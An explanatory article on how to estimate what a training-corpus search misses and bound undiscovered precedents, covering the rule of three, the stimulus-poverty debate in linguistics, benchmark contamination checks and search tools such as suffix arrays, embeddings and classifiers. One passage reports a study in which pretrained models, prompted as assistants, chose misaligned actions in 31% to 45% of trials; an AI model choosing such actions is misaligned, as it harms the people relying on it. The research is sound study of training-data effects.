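# Estimating how much a training-corpus search misses, and bounding the precedents it did not find

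## What does it mean to say that a behaviour has no precedent in the training data?

A language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, its training corpus, and much of what it later writes imitates something in that corpus. When a model does something striking, such as describing an inner life, researchers therefore search the corpus for earlier examples it could have copied. They often find some. When they find none, they may report that the behaviour has no precedent in the training data, although nobody has read all of the billions of documents in it. How far to believe that claim depends on how likely the search was to find an example if one existed. Researchers can estimate this likelihood, at least roughly, and many of the methods were developed for similar problems, such as estimating a surgeon's death rate when no patient has died yet, or the number of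 animals that ecologists never caught.

In 2026 two authors proposed an experiment that depends entirely on the claim that a behaviour has no precedent in the training data. They want to pretrain a model (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model only learns to continue text) on a corpus without any mention of consciousness or similar ideas, and then see whether it still describes experience of its own. They estimate that the computing would cost 3 to 30 million dollars. They would publish both the filtered corpus and the removed text, and have an outsider try to get prohibited text past the filter. A researcher working on a similar project with much smaller models had already spent about a month on the filters alone and found it quite difficult to make them catch everything. The researcher particularly feared that the model would give a positive result and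 somebody would then find plain discussions of consciousness in the filtered corpus.

### Why missing text would make better evidence

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had described a version of the experiment three years earlier in an interview clip, Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). He imagined an AI that learns only from mundane material about balls, castles and toys, and whose teachers never mention consciousness. The teachers then explain how people describe consciousness, and the AI replies that it has been feeling the same thing but did not know how to put it into words.

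Today's models cannot provide evidence of that kind, because their training text is full of people describing what they feel. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models all gave first-person reports of experience when prompts directed their attention to their own processing. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote of "a faint hum of cognitive activity". Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, write in its Transformer Circuits Thread that demonstrations of introspection in the training data give models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents", whether or not they are.

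Suppose, with invented numbers, that after training on ordinary text a model without experience would describe an inner life in 90 trials out of 100, and a model with experience would do so in 95. Such a description would then be almost no evidence of experience. Now suppose a filter removes examples of such descriptions from the corpus, and the figures drop to 5 and 50. A description is now ten times as likely from a model with experience as from one without. Every example the filter misses pushes the 5 back up towards 90, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much the filter missed.

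Experimental evidence supports the idea that such text matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to filter out discussion of AI systems, which removed 9.30% of the pretraining data, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the rest. When they prompted it to act as an AI assistant and choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action, it chose the misaligned one 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on the full corpus. The remaining 31% is hard to interpret because it could come from text that the blocklist missed or from general knowledge that no blocklist for AI would remove.

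### Precedent, prevalence, recall, precision

A *precedent* is a passage in the training data that shows the behaviour in question closely enough that the model could have learned it there. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as close enough. A philosophy paper about the felt quality of pain is clearly a precedent for a model's talk of felt qualities, but a novel whose narrator wonders, remembers and hides her thoughts is a less clear case. One objection to the 2026 proposal was that fiction ties speech to private mental states all the time. According to this objection, filtering out all such passages would change the language itself, while leaving them in would make it hard to defend the claim that the data contains "no discussion of consciousness". In the essay *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness*, the philosopher Robert Long similarly argues that Sutskever's imagined AI,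 which says it has been "feeling" something and did not "know" how to put it, must have picked up those two words somewhere.

A claim that a behaviour has no precedent means little until the people making it write down what would count as one, preferably before they search. Even if the claim is correct, the model might have assembled the idea from many passages, none of which states it.

The next difficulty is the size of the training data. Developers measure training text in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes as single units. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the next stage, mid-training, drew on a pool of 2.19 trillion tokens in 2.52 billion documents.

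*Prevalence* is the share of documents in a collection that contain a precedent. Even a tiny prevalence can leave a model plenty of precedents to learn from. At a prevalence of one in ten million, the Olmo mid-training pool would hold about 252 precedents, and a person reading documents at random would have to read ten million, on average, to find the first.

Researchers use a tool, such as a keyword search or a trained classifier, to pull likely precedents out of a corpus. The tool's *recall* is the share of existing precedents that it finds, and its *precision* is the share of returned passages that really are precedents. Changing the tool's threshold usually raises one and lowers the other. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a classifier to remove medical documents from a web corpus, taking out the highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of the corpus's tokens. Removing more would have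 caught more medical text but also more of the text they wanted to keep, and the text that remained could still teach a model some medicine.

Medicine is a common subject, but when precedents are rare, precision falls sharply. Suppose a tool finds all 252 precedents in the Olmo pool and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other documents. It would return about 2.5 million false positives, and only about one in ten thousand of the documents it flagged would be a real precedent.

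### Three ways to miss

A search can miss an existing precedent because the collection searched did not contain the passage, because the tool did not return it, or because whoever judged the results did not recognise it as a precedent.

Recall depends on the share of precedents that lie in the searched collection, and the collection's share of the tokens can be a poor guide to this. Olmo 3 7B, for example, was trained on 150 billion tokens in mid-training, and its developers used another 45 billion in post-training, where a model learns to converse. Searching only the pretraining text would cover nearly 97% of the total tokens. But it would miss the post-training data, which make up less than 1% of the tokens and are where one would expect to find an assistant talking about itself.

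Influence can also come from outside any corpus that a researcher thinks to search. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers during post-training. After that stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles, a habit that a search of the pre-1931 text would do little to explain.

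The same project shows the second kind of failure. The project filtered its corpus with a classifier for anachronisms, yet the smaller model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the full model had learned some details of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such text can get through when a catalogue gives the wrong date or an old book contains a modern introduction. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports the same problem. It used rules to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' credits, but still describes complete removal as challenging. Dates are an easy case because everyone agrees on what "after 1930" means.

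The third failure happens at the reading stage. A judge may dismiss a robot's monologue in a short story as fiction, though a model could learn from it. Or the tool may return 2.5 million passages and the team read only the top thousand, so nobody recognises a precedent at position 40,000 even though the tool retrieved it.

Overall recall is the product of the three success rates. Suppose the searched collection includes 90% of the precedents, the tool returns 80% of those, and the judges recognise 90% of what it returns:

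0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, or about 0.65

Out of 100 precedents, 10 lie outside the collection, the tool fails to return 18 of the other 90, and the judges miss about 7 of the remaining 72. Each stage misses no more than a fifth of the precedents that reach it, but together they miss more than a third. If only one precedent exists, this search has about a 35% chance of missing it. A perfect retrieval tool would raise the share found only from about 65% to 81%, because the other two stages would still miss some.

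Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is conditional on the stage before. The last 0.9 must be the judges' success rate on precedents that this tool returned from this collection. If the team measured it on textbook examples, but the tool tends to return odd and borderline passages, the true rate is lower and so is the product.

### What a count of zero allows

Suppose that instead of using the search tool, a researcher draws n documents at random from a collection, reads them all and finds no precedent. The prevalence could still be above zero, but high values are implausible, and a short calculation gives an approximate upper limit on the plausible values.

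Write p for the prevalence. A random document lacks a precedent with probability 1 − p, so all n of them lack one with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising an empty sample becomes. The conventional cut-off is the value of p at which an empty sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Hence

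p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The approximation is close even in small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

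If 3,000 random documents contain no precedent, the rule gives an upper bound on prevalence of one in a thousand, so the Olmo mid-training pool could still contain up to 2.5 million documents with a precedent.

In the formula, n is the number of documents drawn at random and judged. A keyword search over 2.5 billion documents that finds nothing does not make n 2.5 billion, because keyword search can miss precedents. If readers recognise only 90% of the precedents they see, the rule limits 0.9 × p, so the bound on p itself loosens to 3.3/n.

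The unit matters too, since a bound per passage is weaker than the same bound per document. John Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* uses the example of proofreading, where 200 clean pages put the chance of a typo at under 1.5% per page. Two hundred clean sentences put it at under 1.5% per sentence, which is a far weaker statement about the book. The draws also have to be independent. Pages on one website tend to resemble each other, so ten whole websites of 300 pages each come closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

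### What "95%" refers to

The 95% describes the method. If many researchers took samples like this and every assumption held, at least 95% of them would calculate an upper bound at or above the true prevalence. Greenland and colleagues (2016) stress the condition about assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Any single bound, once calculated, either holds or does not, so the 95% does not mean there is a 95% chance that the prevalence lies under 3/n. Morey and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call that inference the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. Experienced researchers commit it too, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

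Stating a probability for the prevalence itself requires a *prior*, a description of which values were plausible before the sample was drawn. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the 95% upper bound is again almost exactly 3/n. Other priors give quite different bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three caps the risk at 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and someone who starts from that figure and is fairly sure that the new agent is no more than five times worse ends up 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. In a corpus search, background knowledge can instead raise the estimate. Anyone who knows how much people write about their inner lives has good reason to suspect that finding no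 precedents in a few thousand web pages was bad luck, or that the readers' definition of a precedent was too narrow.

The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues show that using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives her a chance of under 2% of having the disorder, while an estimate based on everything known about the test gives about 5%. The bound was cautious about the test's accuracy, but it gave the less cautious answer to the parents' question of whether their daughter had the disorder. The same can happen with training data. Assuming the highest prevalence the sample allows is cautious when arguing that a model could not have copied its self-description, but it favours the conclusion when arguing that the model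 did copy it.

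## How have claims of absence been supported, and how have they fared?

Linguists were arguing about a claim of absence long before large language models existed. Noam Chomsky held that children know rules of grammar they could not have learned from the speech around them, because the sentences that would teach those rules hardly ever occur. He concluded that some of their knowledge must be inborn. A researcher who argues that a model could not have copied a behaviour from its training corpus reasons in much the same way.

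### Sentences a child might never hear

English speakers turn "The dog in the corner is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such questions could conclude that the first auxiliary (a verb such as "is", "can" or "will") moves, or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves. Both rules work for simple sentences, but moving the first auxiliary in "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" wrongly produces "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?" Children seem never to say this. In a 1987 experiment, children between three and five asked questions of this kind, and none of them made the mistake.

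To learn the right rule from examples, a child would need to hear questions such as "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" In a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget published in 1980, Chomsky said that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without coming across one. He cited no search of any text or recording, and other linguists repeated the claim for two decades.

Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, tested this claim by going through the questions in a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles, which contains about 23,000. The fifteenth question had the right structure, and so did several more of the first 500. One was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?", where moving the first auxiliary would have given "Am what I doing is in the shareholders' best interest?" They found others in an Oscar Wilde play,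 in the script of a television comedy and in a recording of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina ("Where's the other dolly that was in here?"). They estimated that such questions make up at least 1% of the questions in a typical corpus.

One example refutes "never", however many others the search missed. Pullum and Scholz also estimated how many such questions a child hears. A child in a family on welfare, the group that hears the least speech in the study they relied on, hears about 10 million words by age three. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances, of which about 30%, or 750,000, are questions. If 1% of those are of this kind, the child hears 7,500. They argued that even if this rate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750.

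Legate and Yang's *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (2002) replied that finding some examples does not show that a child hears enough of them to learn the rule. It objected that the count should come from speech to children rather than the Wall Street Journal, for which it gives a count of five in the first 500 questions (1%). It also objected that Pullum and Scholz had taken their three examples from the one recording of Nina, out of 56, that contained the most. Across all 56 recordings, only 14 of 20,651 questions (0.07%) could settle the rule, and none of the 14 was a yes-or-no question like Chomsky's. In the recordings of another child, Adam, the count was 4 of 8,889 (0.045%).

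To judge whether such rates are enough, Legate and Yang looked for something else that children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out the subjects of sentences at around three, and some linguists think they learn this from sentences with an empty "there", such as "There's a cat outside". These made up 140 of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2%. If children take equally long to learn both things, Legate and Yang reasoned, the evidence for both should be about equally common, but the evidence for the question rule was 40 times rarer. (The factor of 40 is right when it compares sentences with sentences, 14 in 46,499. The 0.068% that they print beside it is a share of questions.)

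In *Response to Anderson*, a letter to the journal *Language*, Pullum (2009) calls these figures "ballpark guesses", objects that languages do not divide neatly into those that require a subject and those that do not, and says the question "remains open". The linguist Stephen Anderson, whom Pullum criticised, answered that Legate and Yang may not have found the exact threshold, but that anyone who learns from examples must need some minimum number of them.

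The two sides differ less in their numbers than in their conclusions. At Nina's rate, a child who hears 750,000 questions by the age of three would hear about 500 that settle the rule. Pullum and Scholz suggested that 750 might be plenty, whereas Legate and Yang consider the rate negligible. Neither side knew how many a child needs.

Legate and Yang also found no yes-or-no question of Chomsky's type in 66,871 adult sentences, and concluded that Chomsky had not exaggerated. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one such question in 22,000 sentences, so a child who hears 2.5 million utterances could still hear more than a hundred. Even this bound is too tight, because the sentences came from recordings of only two children and so were not independent.

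Neither side measured recall. Legate and Yang list every sentence they found but report no check on how many they missed. Coverage was also low, since the Nina recordings contain fewer than 2% as many sentences as the 2.5 million utterances in Pullum and Scholz's estimate. Researchers who study language models have an advantage because a developer can publish a model's entire training corpus, so a search need not rely on a newspaper or a few dozen recordings. They still have to decide how many precedents would be enough.

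### Searching for one's own test questions

OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, but it could also do arithmetic. Given some worked examples in the prompt, it solved about 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, searched the training data for the test problems, written with either a symbol or a word such as "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems.

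They did not measure recall, and the search must have missed some problems, such as sums set out in columns or with the two numbers swapped. But their argument can hold even if the search missed most of the problems. If memorised answers explained the model's score on addition, about 1,600 of the 2,000 problems would have to be in the training data, and the search would have found only about 1% of them. For subtraction, the figure would be about 0.1%. A search for such short, regular strings is unlikely to miss that many.

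The result excludes only a narrow kind of copying. Finding few of the test problems in the training data is not evidence against the model having learned a method from other worked sums, which the data surely contained in large numbers. Brown and colleagues supported the idea that the model was calculating by separately observing that its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, ran a similar check for a harder task. They described invented languages to several models, without examples, and asked the models to write in them. In one language, words are built from letter pairs that are rare in English. Another is a translation system whose correct answers share no characters with the prompt. Some models followed the rules well. When GPT-4o was asked for a story in the rare-pair language, typically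 more than half of its letter pairs were from the list of rare ones. When the prompt included the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, the share was about 0.2%.

The researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, a phrase about zero being the word boundary or the space symbol, which occurred one to four times in some of the corpora, apparently in unrelated contexts. They also used word-sequence statistics from the corpora to predict how 12 versions of the translation prompts should continue. Across the corpora, the statistics predicted a correct piece of the answer for only one version, and put it in the wrong place. The researchers write that such checks "cannot prove the absence" of exposure but make it much less likely.

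The check did not cover all of the models' training data. Of the models tested (GPT-4o, two settings of Qwen, OLMo and Llama), only OLMo has published training data, so for the others the eight corpora are at best a guide to what their training data might contain. The queries also used the researchers' own wording, so someone else's description of a similar rule, say in a linguistics olympiad puzzle, would probably match none of the 19 strings. This matters little for the researchers' conclusion that no model succeeded by recalling the tasks directly, because a copy of a task would contain its wording. But the search gives little support for a claim that the models had never encountered similar rules.

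### Counting a chatbot's stock phrase

People and machines can describe themselves in countless ways, whereas test questions have a fixed wording. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tried to find out where models learned sentences such as "As an AI language model, I do not possess consciousness". Šekrst searched two large collections of pretraining text using an index that finds every occurrence of an exact sequence of words. The Pile has 383 billion tokens and dates from before chatbot transcripts were common, while Dolma v1.7 has 2.6 trillion tokens and includes such transcripts. Šekrst also counted the phrases in the instruction data used to turn OLMo 2, an open model, into an assistant. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

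| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 |

The last column is approximate because Šekrst estimated the instruction data's token count from its character count. For "as an AI language model", reasonable assumptions give a rate of about 2,400 to 2,900 per billion tokens. This uncertainty is small compared with the difference from Dolma, a factor of nearly 10,000.

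The zero for the Pile is as firm as a count of an exact phrase can be, but the other rows show that it depends heavily on the phrase chosen. Multiplying the rates by the size of the Pile gives about 95 occurrences of "I am an AI" and about 900 of "I don't have feelings", most of which presumably come from people. Phrases that report what a chatbot said, such as "asked the chatbot", occur another 138 times. A researcher who searched only for the phrase with no matches would have missed the places in the corpus where machines speak about themselves.

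Šekrst's search allowed for capital letters at the start of a sentence and for two styles of apostrophe. It would still miss "as a chatbot, I", a Polish translation of the phrase, or a scene in a novel where a robot denies having a soul. The study did not estimate how many such passages there are, so the search's recall for the idea behind the phrase is unknown.

Šekrst states another weakness of the Dolma figure. Dolma v1.7 is a similar corpus standing in for the mixture OLMo 2 was trained on, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.28.

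Even a low rate can amount to many copies in a large corpus. At 0.28 per billion, Dolma contains about 730 copies of the phrase, while the instruction data, which is about 4,000 times smaller, contains about 1,740. OLMo 2 therefore had hundreds of chances to see the phrase in pretraining. Šekrst had expected the Dolma text to teach the model the denial, but it did not. After "As an AI language model, I don't have", the model gave the word "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 at the end of pretraining and 0.25 after training on the instruction data.

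The base model did sometimes write in the first person as an AI, however, and 74% of those passages came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. The rare examples in pretraining may have been enough for it to play a machine that talks about itself, but not enough to make this its default voice. Legate and Yang's question of how much evidence is enough therefore has a different answer for each of these two behaviours, and a claim of absence about one would not apply to the other.

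### Text from after the cutoff

People who train models only on old text claim that their corpus contains nothing written after a cutoff date. This is easier to check than most claims of absence, because if a model with an earlier cutoff can describe events of 1964, its training data included text from 1964 or later.

The developers of the 1913 model found two likely sources of leaks by working backwards from its answers. The model correctly answered that Czecho-Slovakia was founded in 1918, and a matching passage was in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The developers had filtered on a date field that gives the year of printing for a book but may give the year of the first volume for a series, so a volume printed decades later could pass. An earlier version of the model produced information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a volume of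 the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The source of a third answer, that the International Labour Organization dates from 1919, is still unknown, according to *A Language Model from 1913*.

They also systematically asked the model about events before and after the cutoff. One version gave the right year and some correct further detail for only one of 1,168 later events (0.1%). This is weak evidence that the model had not read about the later events, because the same version did so for only 6.2% of the events before 1913, many of which its books must describe. If the model recalls later events no better than earlier ones, one correct answer could mean that it has read about 16 or so later events, and more if the leaked text mentions them only in passing. Under a looser standard that did not require the right year, the model's best score on the earlier events was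 still only 20.5%.

The test was more sensitive for talkie, the pre-1931 model, which recalled 34.5% of the earlier events under the strict standard. Talkie scored zero on the later events, although an earlier run of the same model had correctly dated the New Deal to 1933.

The corpus in *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) contains 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, nearly all from scanned periodicals and books. Kocur tried to measure how much later text remained in it by searching for words such as "Gestapo", publishers' marks such as ISBNs, and dates after 1918. Kocur also used the share of words in the spelling that became standard in 1918 as supporting evidence.

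Many obvious search terms turned out to be useless. The word for telephone occurs in 72,719 documents from the period, and "Stalin" was a surname in the press in 1914. An encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289. After calibrating the list of terms, Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including 418 duplicates. The removed documents made up 2.47% of the text. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

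That last figure is weak evidence of what remains, since Kocur had removed documents for containing the word. The audit also had less to work with than it seems, because an earlier cleaning step had removed lines with too few alphabetic words, and those lines contained 47% of all the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. That step removed some later material, but also dates that could have shown that the rest of a document was late. Kocur read some of the doubtful documents that had survived the filters and found one more real leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in 1920.

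After training the models, Kocur checked the catalogue record of every document from Wolne Lektury, a Polish digital library that supplied 2,714 clean transcriptions. Ninety were certainly too late for the corpus, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. They had been included because the library classifies a work by the period of the original, not the translation. These documents make up 0.04% of the corpus, or about 9 megabytes out of 23 gigabytes. Adding every other translation whose translator lived past 1918, and every untranslated work whose author did, gives an upper limit of 0.38%, or about 87 megabytes.

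The models seem to have learned little from it. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest one answered 1896 and described a building collapse. Kocur also tested that model on 14 modern words that had played no part in the filtering, such as those for penicillin and helicopter. These were as hard for it to predict as the words the filter had targeted, so the gaps in its knowledge are not limited to the vocabulary Kocur searched for.

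Of these searches, only the audit of the Polish corpus includes a number for what it might have missed. That number covers only Wolne Lektury, which makes up about 0.7% of the text, and its upper limit would mean that roughly half of that portion is from after 1918. For the scanned documents, which make up the other 99.3%, Kocur reports "a residual risk beyond it" and gives no figure.

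## How much do corpus search tools miss?

Suppose a model writes "I feel a quiet curiosity when I read your questions", and a researcher wants to know whether the training data contains anything it could have copied. The corpus might hold that sentence word for word. It might instead hold one of these rewordings:

- a synonym swap: "I feel a gentle curiosity when I read your questions."
- a restructured sentence: "Reading your questions stirs a quiet curiosity in me."
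- a translation: "Ich spüre eine leise Neugier, wenn ich deine Fragen lese."
- a fictional scene: "The ship's computer had finished with the child's letter. It went back to the last line anyway, because it wanted to know what became of the dog."

We assume that the researcher's definition of a precedent includes all four. The table shows which ones each kind of tool could find if the researcher searched for the original sentence. The entries follow from how the tools work, not from tests.

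| Tool | Synonym swap | Restructured | Translation | Fictional scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the whole sentence | no | no | no | no |
| Soft matching of word sequences | yes | no | no | no |
| Keyword ranking | yes | yes | no | no |
| Embedding search | yes | yes | with a multilingual model | unlikely |
| A language model reading every document | yes | yes | if it knows German | if its instructions include fiction |

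### Exact strings

Scanning trillions of words for every query would take too long, so exact-search programs sort the corpus beforehand. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, takes the text from each position to the end of the corpus and sorts all these endings alphabetically. The sorted list of positions is called a *suffix array*. For the text "to be or not to be", the endings in order are "be", "be or not to be", "not to be", "or not to be", "to be" and "to be or not to be".

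All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other. The two endings that begin with "to be" are the last two on the list. The program finds them by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding half of what remains. With a trillion positions, this takes about 40 steps.

Infini-gram's index takes up about six times as much space as the text. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 44% of the text's size with an FM-index, a structure common in genetics. The index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, plus the character that precedes every suffix in the text. These characters compress well because suffixes that start alike often follow the same character. The program can step backwards through them to rebuild the missing entries and the text, so it stores neither.

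A search of either index finds every exact occurrence of a phrase in the indexed text. But it misses a passage if one word has been changed, and a line break or scanning error can also cause a miss.

A researcher can search for fragments instead. Of the two variants, "When I read your questions" would find only the synonym swap, and "a quiet curiosity" would find only the restructured sentence. The longest fragment both share with the original is "your questions", which must occur too often for anyone to read all the results.

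Tracing programs choose the fragments automatically. For each position in a model's output, the program in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) finds the longest stretch starting there that occurs in the corpus, then ranks the stretches by how rare their words are. It joins two overlapping stretches only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. An older program, OLMoTrace, joins all overlapping stretches, so it can show a "source" passage that isn't in the corpus. Both programs work well for finding copied text, but they trace a reworded idea only where it shares a run of words with the output.

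### Similar words in the same order

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extends exact search to allow similar words. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words used in similar ways close together. For the query "olympics gold medal", it lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each of these with words similar to "gold", drops the pairs that do not occur, and does the same for "medal". Dropping these candidates early lets it search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds.

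The program scores each match from the similarities c₁, c₂, … of the paired words:

1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000

The score is a little below the similarity of the least similar pair. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "bronze medals" scores 0.62 against "gold medal". Several loose replacements lower the score further, and four as loose as "bronze" for "gold" would bring it down to about 0.48. Inserted and deleted words also lower it, though "the" and "of" have little effect.

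In their corpus, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, so a search for only the first spelling would find less than 1% of the combined occurrences. A higher score does not always mean a closer meaning. "Olympics silver medalist" scores 84.8%, while "olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query, scores 82.0%.

The program compares words one by one, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" or find the restructured sentence about curiosity, whose words come in a different order.

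### Keywords

Keyword ranking ignores word order. BM25, a standard method, scores each document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight, so "curiosity" would count for much more than "I" or "when". The restructured sentence would score well, but so would every article about curiosity that mentions questions, and a reader who stops at the top hundred results would miss any precedent ranked lower.

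A keyword filter flags every document that contains certain words, instead of ranking documents. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of 795 English keywords for finding cybersecurity texts. The list missed texts in other languages, and 17 of the keywords were so general that they brought in many unrelated texts.

The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to remove discussion of AI came closer to a search for an idea. It flagged any document that contained a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", with a word from another list, which included "dangerous" and "consciousness". They wanted it to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

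Meeting that target is weak evidence of recall on other documents, because they wrote the list with those 230 in mind. They had also gathered many of the labelled documents by searching for science-fiction terms, and most of the rest came from collections of writing about AI safety. A story about a machine at odds with its makers that used none of the usual words probably would not have been included in the test.

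### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The researcher splits the corpus into chunks, computes a vector for each, and compares it with the query's vector. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The researcher keeps every chunk whose similarity to the query is above some threshold.

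A search can miss a precedent for several reasons. If a chunk contains one sentence about a machine's feelings and ten about shipping, its vector mostly represents shipping. A precedent's similarity to the query may also fall just below the threshold. And in a large corpus, the program usually compares the query with only some of the chunks. The index in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) covers a full training corpus of about 11 billion chunks, each represented by 1,024 numbers. It groups the vectors into clusters and searches only those nearest to the query, so it can miss a close match in another cluster.

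Few developers search a whole corpus this thoroughly. *IronLLM* (2026) looked for test questions in its model's pretraining data by checking for overlapping five-word sequences. It used embeddings, followed by a language model and a human reader, only for the much smaller fine-tuning data. To find out which questions a model's pretraining data could answer, *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) first looked for documents that contained a question's main keywords, and used embeddings only if none of those documents was relevant.

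### Reading every document

A classifier can score every document for whether it contains the subject. Its recall depends heavily on the threshold. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs low enough to catch 99% of the medical documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents the classifier flagged were not medical. At the threshold that best balanced recall and precision, it would have missed 15% of the medical documents.

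Simple classifiers can do far worse. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports a test on 104 million web documents, using websites that people had checked by hand. A basic word-based classifier found only 25.2% of the 330,934 documents from sites about web programming. Another found 98.5% of the mathematics documents, but only by keeping nearly half of the collection. Labels based on a large language model's annotations found most of the documents in both subjects while keeping much less of the collection.

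Scoring whole documents also hides short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), one classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but a finer-grained classifier found medical tokens in about 77%. At least 59% of documents therefore contained some medical text without being marked as medical. A search that scores whole documents could similarly miss a reflection on inner life in the middle of a travel blog.

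Running a good classifier over billions of documents takes a lot of compute, so developers often put a faster filter in front of it. In one version of the pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), only documents with at least two blocked terms go on to a classifier. This removed fewer harmless documents but missed more of the unwanted ones. The first filter limits recall, because even a perfect classifier cannot find a precedent that never reaches it. The fictional scene contains neither "robot" nor "consciousness", so the first filter could easily miss it.

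### What tests on benchmark questions found

Most measurements of what these tools miss come from research on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions for language models. A model's score may be too high if its training data contains the benchmark's questions, so researchers search the data for these *contaminated* questions.

Yoneda and colleagues took 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks and searched the 1.4-trillion-token corpus for ten-token pieces of each one. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its pieces occurred. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching flagged another 36. They read those 36 and found 29 real matches. In 18, the corpus had the same question with small changes, such as an added comma, and in 11 it had the same problem with different numbers. If all 338 exact matches were real too, exact search found 338 of the 367 real matches found by either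 method, or 92%.

That 92% is a share of only what the two methods found together. Both would miss a question restated in a different order, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of seven models for questions from 13 benchmarks and found that the match rate depended heavily on the length of the pieces they searched for. In the Llama models' training data, 33.8% of the questions in PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks, had at least one match when the pieces were ten tokens long, and 67.9% did when they were eight.

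To test whether the additional matches had helped a model, the researchers compared its score on the whole benchmark with its score on the questions that had no match. If the matches had helped, the first score should be higher. For the largest Llama model, the difference on PIQA was about 4 points when they searched for pieces longer than eight tokens, and it grew when they used eight-token pieces. They concluded that searching for pieces longer than eight tokens misses contaminated questions on nearly every benchmark. Requiring a piece to occur more than once in the corpus also missed questions that had helped the models.

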